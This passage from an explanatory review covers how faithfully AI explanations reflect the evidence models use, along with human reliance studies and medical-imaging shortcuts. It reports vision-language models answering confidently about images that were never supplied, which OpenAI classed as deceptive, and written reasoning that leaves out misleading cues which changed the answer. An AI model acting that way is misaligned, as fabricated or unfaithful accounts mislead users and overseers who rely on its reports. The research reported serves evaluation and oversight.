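The cleaning removes too many questions. Three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate about 49% of them by luck (1 − 0.8³). The cleaning also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, because all the models get those wrong without the image. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is below chance. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. The models' ranking changed after cleaning on two of the three benchmarks.

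The MMMU-Pro row is also good evidence that these models do use images. None of them could answer the remaining 428 questions without the images, and with the images they answered about 70% correctly. Asadi and colleagues write that they "do not claim that models never use images". Their results show that we can't tell from a correct answer and a fluent description whether the model used the image. For any one question, the model may have used the image, the text or both. If either is enough on its own, removing the image doesn't change the answer.

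### Training models to notice

Before *Mirage* appeared, OpenAI had run a similar test, asking models questions about charts that had been removed. OpenAI classed 87% of its o3 model's answers as deceptive. The rate was 9% for GPT-5, which had been rewarded during training for reporting when it could not complete a task, including when an image was missing.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 34% for GPT-5.1 and 89% for GPT-5.2 when the prompts strictly limited the form of the answer, such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following those rules over admitting that it could not answer. This accounts for only part of the increase, because GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the time under looser rules, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1.

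Ahmed and colleagues tested ten smaller open-weight models with correct, wrong and black images. The models answered as if the wrong or black image supported the question in 45 to 88% of cases. After the researchers trained the models to refuse when given the same kinds of mismatch, the rates fell to between 3 and 18%. Training one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only on correct images raised its rate from 45% to 96%. Larger versions of this model had lower rates before any such training, but the rate for the 72-billion-parameter version was still 28%.

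The trained models also refused more questions they could have answered. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals on correct images rose from 3% to 15% on average, and one version of another model refused 44%. Wrong images of the same kind as the correct one, such as another patient's X-ray, remained the hardest to catch. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never accepted a black image, but it still accepted 24% of these similar images, down from 38% before training.

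A separate program can also check whether the image and the question belong together before releasing an answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP for this. Across 14 models and 19,004 samples, the best versions of the check reduced mirage rates from 57–75% to about 6 or 7%. However, the model may still ignore an image that matches the question.

### Two possible causes

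Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for internal signs of mirages in models that had been given the image. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. If the model responded that it could not answer when the image was missing, they labelled its answer with the image as grounded. By rewording questions slightly, they found pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, to distinguish mirage-like answers from grounded ones.

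On VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about medical scans, the best probe of this type on the main internal layers was right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for Qwen3-32B-VL. Chance was 50%, and a classifier that used only the words of the responses was right about 60% of the time. A probe that compared activations with and without the image was right over 95% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the labels came from comparing answers with and without the image.

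They propose that mirages have two causes. With textual bias, the model answers from the question and ignores the image. With a spurious image, the question leads the model to represent visual content that is not there, and it answers from that. For VQA-RAD, another model classified 98% of the questions with mirage-like answers as needing the image, compared with 58% and 50% for two other benchmarks. The wording of VQA-RAD questions also made the right answer less likely on average for Ovis, so the text alone seems a poor explanation for Ovis's mirages on that benchmark.

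Removing benchmark questions that give away their answers would reduce textual bias but do little about spurious images. The evidence for these two causes is still thin, and Ben-Levi and colleagues present them as a hypothesis. Separating the causes should have improved their probes, but training the probes only on questions that seemed to need the image did not help. Nobody has yet changed the supposed internal image and observed whether the answer changes. Some labels may also be wrong, because a model that read the scan properly could give the same answer as one that guessed.

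If spurious images exist, a written description could accurately reflect the model's process but be false about the picture. Someone who checked the description against the model's activations might then approve it, even though checking it against the picture would reveal the error.

### Planting a misleading cue

Another kind of test adds a known influence and checks whether the explanation mentions it. In a typical question from *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026), a model had to name the colour of an eight-sided shape among other shapes. The researchers left the shape unchanged but added marks to the image, a written hint, or both, to suggest a particular wrong answer. Without a cue, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly called one such shape purple. With either cue, it called the shape red, and its written reasoning did not mention the cue.

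They repeated the test on 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues. With marks in the image, the model chose the suggested wrong answer 44 times, and 40 of those explanations did not mention the marks. When a written hint also suggested that answer, the model chose it 49 times, but only six explanations mentioned neither cue. Someone who counted only unmentioned cues would have seen the failure rate drop from 80% to 12% of scenes and concluded that the model had improved.

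The explanations became more honest mainly about the written hint. Of the 49 wrong answers, 35 came with explanations that mentioned only the hint, and eight came with explanations that mentioned the marks. The test cannot show whether the model failed to notice the marks or noticed them and left them out. Asking the model to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues did not make it less likely to follow them. In a comparison on 40 scenes, the number of wrong answers with no cue mentioned fell from six to zero, but the model still chose the suggested answer 39 times.

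The pattern varied among the other three open models, Qwen3.5-9B, InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma3-4B. On photographs with recoloured objects, adding the hint to the marks increased both wrong answers and unmentioned cues in all four open models. The researchers also tested three newer commercial models, none of which was its developer's strongest. The table shows how often each commercial model chose the wrong answer that both cues suggested, with the number of explanations that mentioned neither cue in brackets.

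| Model | Coloured shapes | Recoloured photographs | Art style and visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 12 of 34 (6) | 0 of 48 | 19 of 22 (19) |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | 15 of 36 (2) | 2 of 49 (0) | 19 of 21 (4) |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 20 of 42 (0) | – | – |

The samples are small, but the same model could follow none of the cues on one task and nearly all of them, without mentioning them, on another. The two tasks differ in difficulty as well as subject. People rely more on suggestions when they are unsure, so following a cue about art style may be less surprising than following one about a plainly visible colour.

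### What an unmentioned cue proves

Researchers disagree about whether leaving out a cue makes written reasoning unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such reasoning can mislead and that nobody should rely on it without further checks to understand a model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), a reply to an earlier version of that paper, argues that many explanations that researchers call unfaithful are only incomplete, because a model combines a huge number of influences and a few sentences have to leave most of them out.

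Zaman and Srivastava tested text-only models, mainly Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, with larger Llama and Qwen models as a check. They added hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed a smaller model's answer, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention the hint. Replacing those explanations with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so the written reasoning had some influence even though it omitted the hint.

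Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question. With 16 attempts, Gemma mentioned the professor at least once for about 90% of the questions. They take this as a sign that the model could report the hint but usually left it out for brevity. However, a model with only a 13% chance of mentioning a hint in each explanation would also have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts, and a user normally sees one explanation. For hints hidden in metadata or in the pattern of marked answers, extra attempts made almost no difference in the smaller models. Zaman and Srivastava accept that these omissions look more like real unfaithfulness.

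Their strongest evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, *c* the reasoning written without the hint, and *c*ₕ the reasoning written with it. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

Suppose the probability is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the reasoning it produced, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.25 with only that reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.15. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three smaller models on every task, even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the decision and was not just added afterward to justify it.

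But reasoning can influence an answer simply by stating it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 photographs with misleading cues, giving it the reasoning it had written before the cues were added. It got 30 right. It got 38 right when given only its earlier answer, and one right when given the reasoning with the answer removed. The edited reasoning was mostly generic, so this doesn't show that reasoning about an image never matters. But an indirect effect like the one Zaman and Srivastava measured could come largely from a sentence that names the answer.

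The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues still recommend written reasoning for communication and monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all of it is faithful. They differ mainly over whether a faithful explanation must include every important influence. For someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, an explanation that omits the cue that changed the answer is seriously flawed, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

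Some failures go beyond omission. In text-only tests added to its GPT-5.2 report in April 2026, OpenAI describes reasoning in which the model wrote that it should not use a hint, although the hint still made wrong answers more likely. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote that a purple shape was red, its explanation misdescribed the picture and did not mention the cue. Anyone with the picture could have caught that error, but doing so would not have revealed the cue.

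## What readers do with an explanation

An explanation protects people from wrong answers only if they compare it with the picture and draw the right conclusions. Readers of a heat map also have to work out what about the marked region mattered. A doctor who sees a lesion there will probably assume that the network responded to the lesion, as a doctor would. A written explanation leaves less to work out, but readers may accept it simply because it would be a good reason for the answer.

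### Trust, accuracy and reliance

Trust is how dependable people think a system is, and accuracy is how often their own final answers are right. Appropriate reliance means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another. For this reason, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues assessed all three in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, where they tested a model that estimates a fetus's age from images.

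In a hypothetical example, a reader judges 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and the system's advice is right in 80. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct final answers | 70 + 10 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
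| Under-reliance | 12.5% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 80% |

With explanations, the reader follows 92 recommendations instead of 80 and is worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. The reader now accepts six errors they used to catch and six right recommendations they used to reject. Accuracy stays at 80, the same score as someone who accepted every recommendation without looking, so a study that reported only accuracy would find that the explanations had no effect. If the system's errors are mostly missed cancers, the harm from accepting six more errors outweighs the benefit of accepting six more right recommendations.

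The effect on accuracy depends on how good the advice is. If a share *p* of the advice is right, and the reader follows right advice at rate *r* and wrong advice at rate *w*, then

accuracy = *p* · *r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)

Suppose the explanations change *r* from 87.5% to 95% and *w* from 50% to 80%, as in the example. If the advice is right 90% of the time, the explanations would raise accuracy from about 84% to 87.5%. If it is right 60% of the time, they would lower accuracy from 72.5% to 65%. Two experiments could therefore give opposite results for the same explanations, even if readers responded to them in the same way.

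A reader who gives the same wrong answer as the system might have made that mistake without its advice. To tell whether the advice persuaded the reader, researchers have to record the reader's answer before showing the advice.

### Predicting a network's answers

People who understand a network should be able to predict what it will do. Colin and colleagues tested this with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, people studied five pictures with the network's answers, and some also saw heat maps. Everyone then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without maps. One group saw maps that had nothing to do with the network, to check whether any overlay would make people pay closer attention. The table shows how often predictions were right in the last round. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

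| | No map | Unrelated map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Two species of fox | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

The network that distinguished huskies from wolves relied on the background, so a map that marked the snow gave people nearly all the information they needed. SmoothGrad and two related methods helped with the leaves, but Grad-CAM did not help significantly. None of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues found that the marked regions of the two species looked very similar, so knowing where to look may not have been enough.

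Counterfactual images, which are copies with one element changed, can show which detail of a region matters. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heat map. The counterfactual images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

Even a heat map that helps people predict a network's output may not help them classify images themselves. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which heat maps did not make people more accurate at classifying images, whether the maps marked relevant or irrelevant areas. Participants could see the whole image, so they may have had little use for a map.

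### Noticing a bad reason

A system that assists or replaces train drivers would have to recognise danger, and the people who approve it would want to know what it treats as dangerous. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) tested whether 33 people could judge what an AI treats as dangerous from example pictures. They saw a photograph of someone near railway tracks and a decision, "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and said whether they agreed. Next they saw parts of five other photographs, which supposedly showed what the AI had recognised, and rated how well the AI had done its job. There was no real AI, so Müller could choose exactly what the five examples had in common with the original.

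| What the examples shared with the original photograph | Average rating (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Same action, same relation to the tracks | 62.8 |
| Various actions, same relation to the tracks | 54.8 |
| One wrong action throughout, same relation to the tracks | 56.6 |
| Same action, various relations to the tracks | 39.9 |
| Only a surface detail, such as clothing | 31.9 |

Müller expected people to approve of examples with various actions. Someone on the tracks is in danger whether walking or standing, so a good system should ignore the difference. But people rated these examples no higher than those that got the action wrong every time. They were much better at noticing when the examples ignored the person's position relative to the tracks.

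Agreement with the decision mattered even more. When people agreed with it, their ratings averaged 44 to 51, even if the examples shared only clothing or another surface detail. When they disagreed, their ratings averaged 33 to 41, even if the examples matched the photograph precisely. These ratings were not mistakes, because the instructions allowed people to take the decision into account, but they do mean that a favourable rating is poor evidence that a system has good reasons.

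In a follow-up, *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked whether people object when a system relies on something irrelevant. The five examples now had either the same background as the original or a mixture of backgrounds. If the background never changes, the system has probably used it and might fail at another location. An instruction video had warned the 59 participants that examples can be too similar, in which case the system may not cope with other images.

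People gave the system an average rating of 55.0 when the examples had the same background and 53.6 when the backgrounds varied, which is not a significant difference. Forty people showed no clear preference, 14 clearly preferred the same background, and only five clearly preferred varied ones. When the examples varied in the person's distance from the tracks, which does matter, people rated the system higher if the background stayed the same, even though this looks like a sign that the system was using a shortcut.

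Müller and Klausing suggest that people answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have considered what matters for danger instead of working out what the system had used, which would explain why they noticed distance and overlooked the background. The participants were not railway or AI experts, who might do better. But a real system's shortcut would be harder to spot than an exactly repeated background. For instance, the examples might all come from rural areas or all show sunny weather.

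### Skin conditions

Bad explanations do more harm when people act on them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 623 people without medical training decide whether pictures showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 pictures with and without advice from a network that was right on ten and wrong on two. Everyone saw the network's answer and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar pictures with the same label, or a written explanation.

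The written explanations came from GPT-4V, a vision-language model that was given the label another network had chosen and wrote reasons for it. GPT-4V therefore had no way to report what that network had relied on. The table shows how much the advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shown with the answer | When the network was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
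| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the network more, whether it was right or wrong. They had the best overall results because the network was right on ten of the 12 pictures, though the overall differences between the four types were not significant. If the effects stayed the same, written explanations would give worse results than showing only the network's answer and confidence once the network's accuracy fell below about 58%. At that level, any of this advice would make people less accurate than they were on their own.

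In one case, the network misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. The explanation cited a real warning sign of melanoma: "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely included signs that were absent from the image. More often, the signs were only partly present or hard to make out, and a person without training could not easily notice this.

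The same team gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin condition in each picture. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, and advice raised this by about 21 percentage points. Wrong advice hardly lowered their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because doctors who were usually wrong without help had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who swapped a wrong diagnosis for the network's wrong one would not have lowered measured accuracy.

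A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task partly addresses this. More students than doctors were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on pictures that the network also got right. But someone who ignored the network would also count as deferential if they happened to miss the pictures it got wrong, and less skilled people are more likely to do so because they miss more pictures. The same problem weakens the study's finding that people who deferred most had performed worst without help.

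Doctors gained 25.8 points from the AI's answer and confidence alone and 17.7 from the written explanations, but the difference was not significant. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share of deferential doctors rose by 19 points when they saw the advice before making their own diagnosis.

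Explanations have had mixed results with specialists. Chanda and colleagues (2024) built a system that explains its melanoma diagnoses by marking regions and describing them in words. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, they report that dermatologists trusted the system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when they saw explanations as well as answers. Xu and colleagues cite the study as one that found no significant difference in accuracy. A later experiment with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found that they were more accurate with explanations than with answers alone. The gain did not depend on experience, so expertise may matter less among specialists than the contrast between doctors and lay people suggests.

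### Brain scans and radiology cases

For doctors who are already good at a task, an AI's answer alone may provide most of the benefit. The 2026 review describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its answer, and then with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the answer and to 88.5% with the map added, but the second increase was not significant.

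A larger experiment found more benefit from marking the scan. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 people look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with both the answer and annotations on the scan. The annotations reduced under-reliance on the AI and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

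*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives further figures. The readers were 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees, and the AI's advice was right on 80% of scans. Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84. For a reader who would otherwise be right on 80% of scans, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. The 1.84 figure excludes the scans on which the AI was wrong, and it combines the effect of the annotations with that of the AI's answer.

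Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. How often the advice is right may explain part of this. If it is right on 40 scans and wrong on ten, readers have four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. In the invented example without explanations, under-reliance of 12.5% and over-reliance of 50% lead to the same number of errors. Hospitals with a less accurate system, or with patients for whom its errors are especially dangerous, could reasonably worry more about over-reliance.

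The format of a written explanation can also affect how accurate its readers are. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, using a short description and at least one scan per case. Some worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists given the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those given the plain diagnosis.

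Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was right. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of diagnoses, but not when it is compared with the plain diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the first diagnosis on the list 80% of the time. They adopted the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain format. These two rates come from very few cases, since GPT-4 made only four errors with step-by-step reasoning and five with the plain format.

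GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%) or a list, judged by its first item (65%). The advantage of reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this also removed the cases where the advice made the most difference.

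Like the people who rated the railway system, radiologists responded mainly to the answer and did not seem to pay close attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When the diagnosis was right, they adopted it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was not.

### Explanations that readers can check

Readers have little reason to check an explanation if solving the problem themselves would take the same effort. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, but not when they were as complex as the task. Paying people for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

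*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. The study divided 100 university students into five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a heat map, a written explanation, or the probability the AI gave each option. The AI gave each student in those four groups six right answers and four wrong ones.

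Students who worked alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The groups with AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Students with written explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers, but replaced only 16.2% of its wrong ones with the correct solution. Students with probabilities accepted 75.8% of the right answers and corrected 37.5% of the wrong ones. The difference in correcting errors narrowly missed statistical significance, and the wrong answers came from different models, so some may have been easier to spot.

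In an earlier experiment with 27 students, confidence rose after an explanation but accuracy did not. Students first tried each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw a heat map or a written explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left their confidence almost unchanged. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but confidence had risen from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

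Written explanations worked much better for logic questions from the American law school admission test. Another 80 students answered ten of these, again with an AI that was right on six. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%, which was better than the AI alone. The group with explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5% for the group without them.

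One likely reason is that readers can check an explanation of an argument against the argument line by line. To check a description of a visual pattern, they have to translate each sentence back into shapes, which is nearly as much work as solving the puzzle. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 explained the logic questions, so better explanations could account for some of the difference. Even on the logic questions, students left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

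Annotations on a brain scan are easier to check than most explanations, because a radiologist can look at the marked spot and decide whether there is blood without searching the whole scan again. This works even if the network relied on something else, so an unfaithful annotation can still help with one patient. But the radiologist then has no warning that the network's real evidence might fail on the next patient. When the network reports no bleeding, there is no marked spot to check, which may be why the annotations helped most on scans that did show bleeding.

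## Medical images

Three well-known cases from 2018 to 2024 show how researchers found medical networks relying on the wrong evidence. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found similar problems, including in models that answer in words.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from the first two sources and kept the Indiana X-rays for an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a neural network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

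A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even the first figure was misleading, because a network could score well just by identifying where an X-ray came from. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would therefore give an AUC of about (0.91 + 0.80) / 2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this and got 0.861.

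Information about which hospital an image came from doesn't help the network when all the images come from the same hospital. Its AUC was 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on images from NIH, about the same as for networks trained at each hospital alone.

A separate network could tell Mount Sinai and NIH images apart more than 99.9% of the time. To test whether this ability caused the drop in Indiana, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

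| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better an image's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the experiment is still good evidence about the cause, since the researchers changed only how well the hospital predicted the disease.

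On average, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image, so covering the metal token that technicians place in the corner would not have hidden the hospital. Training on images from a single hospital has a similar problem. A network could perfectly distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those taken in its emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

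### COVID-19 from two sources

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this situation by combining 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with more than 112,000 NIH images from before the pandemic. Their networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly elsewhere, even though those images all came from the same region, with and without COVID-19.

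DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better, and the drop remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. Heat maps sometimes marked the lungs, but also the letters that show left and right, arrows from publications, and the edges of the image.

The researchers then trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive, and positive ones look negative. The generator changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease, but it also added or removed the letters and altered the borders. Finally, the researchers swapped the letters between positive and negative X-rays. This changed the networks' predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size, confirming that the networks relied on the letters, as the heat maps had suggested.

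Better data collection may prevent some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that differences in sharpness and contrast could be used to predict the label in COVIDx, a widely used dataset, but found no such shortcuts in three professionally curated datasets.

An outside test can miss a shortcut that exists at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in both of their collections. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it and still pass the test. Zech and colleagues describe a more worrying shortcut, the chest tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists this among the documented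 shortcuts in medical imaging. A network that relies on the tube might do well at every hospital that tests it on old X-rays, but it would miss patients who have not yet had treatment.

### Knee X-rays and diet

In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans, which a knee X-ray should not reveal. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project, and numbered over 25,000, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, which are modest scores but better than guessing.

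The team traced the predictions to differences between clinics and X-ray equipment. Koback, Hill and colleagues had earlier trained a network to identify the clinic from a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy (*Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, 2024). According to *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own hospital group, Dartmouth Health, a network could also learn the year of the X-ray. Removing these clues one by one helped only slightly, because the networks then used others.

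The networks may have drawn some of their evidence from the knees themselves. For example, men's and women's knees differ, and their drinking habits might too. But the prediction would still not be a useful discovery about beer. The networks also came with heat maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls spurious. A heat map that marks part of the knee can make even a prediction about beans look like a medical finding.

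Studies that predict how knee arthritis will progress have often used the same images. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026) found that only nine studies (27%) tested their models on independent data, and the models consistently did worse on it. Five studies claimed to have used outside data but had only held back data from one clinic in the same project, which followed the same protocols as the other clinics. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, which reviewed papers from 2010 to 2024, concluded more broadly that most machine-learning studies of medical images neither test for shortcuts nor report them.

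### Heat maps and the location of disease

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared how well seven heat-map methods and radiologists located disease. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small findings and those with complicated shapes, as one would expect from a method that stretches a coarse grid over the image. A low score may also result from what the network relies on, since a faithful map of a network that relies on a metal token would highlight the token instead of the lungs.

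Radiologists also disagree about where the evidence is. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, had two radiologists review 120 boxes that other radiologists had drawn around findings on chest X-rays. One judged that 58 of the boxes covered the main location of the finding and the other 47, with only 40 boxes in common. The boxes for an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) were always accurate, but those for fluid in the lungs almost never were, probably because the fluid spreads over a large area.

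A network can rely on a shortcut even when its explanation map highlights the right area. *Mask of Truth* (2025) covered different parts of medical images and measured how well networks still performed. For chest X-rays, this gave strong evidence that the networks used irrelevant areas. For glaucoma detection from photographs of the back of the eye, the accuracy figures revealed no shortcut, but the study warns that a network could still use the wrong feature within the correct region.

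### Skin lesions and edited images

Counterfactual images can show which feature a classifier uses, as well as where it is in the image. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), DeGrave, Lee and colleagues applied them to five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. An image generator altered each picture until the classifier's prediction changed, while keeping the rest of the picture as similar as possible. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the differences.

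Some of the changes made medical sense, such as those to the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others, such as those to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, should not affect the diagnosis.

The generator does not label its changes, so the dermatologists had to decide which ones mattered medically. But if a picture becomes darker and its pigment pattern also changes, they cannot tell from the comparison alone which change affected the classifier. Researchers would still have to edit each feature separately, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on COVID-19 X-rays.

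The edited images also have to look real, or the classifier may respond to flaws in them. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025), eye specialists could hardly tell edited retinal images from real ones. *RoentMod* (2026) uses synthetic edits of chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts.

### Swapping the X-ray

The models discussed earlier that described missing images might still use an image when they receive one. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, most of which asked whether a particular finding was present. For those questions, they kept the wording and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. The correct answer stayed the same in one test and became the opposite in the other. Someone who read every X-ray perfectly would never change their answer in the first test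 and would always change it in the second.

| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers that changed, same label | Correct answers that changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
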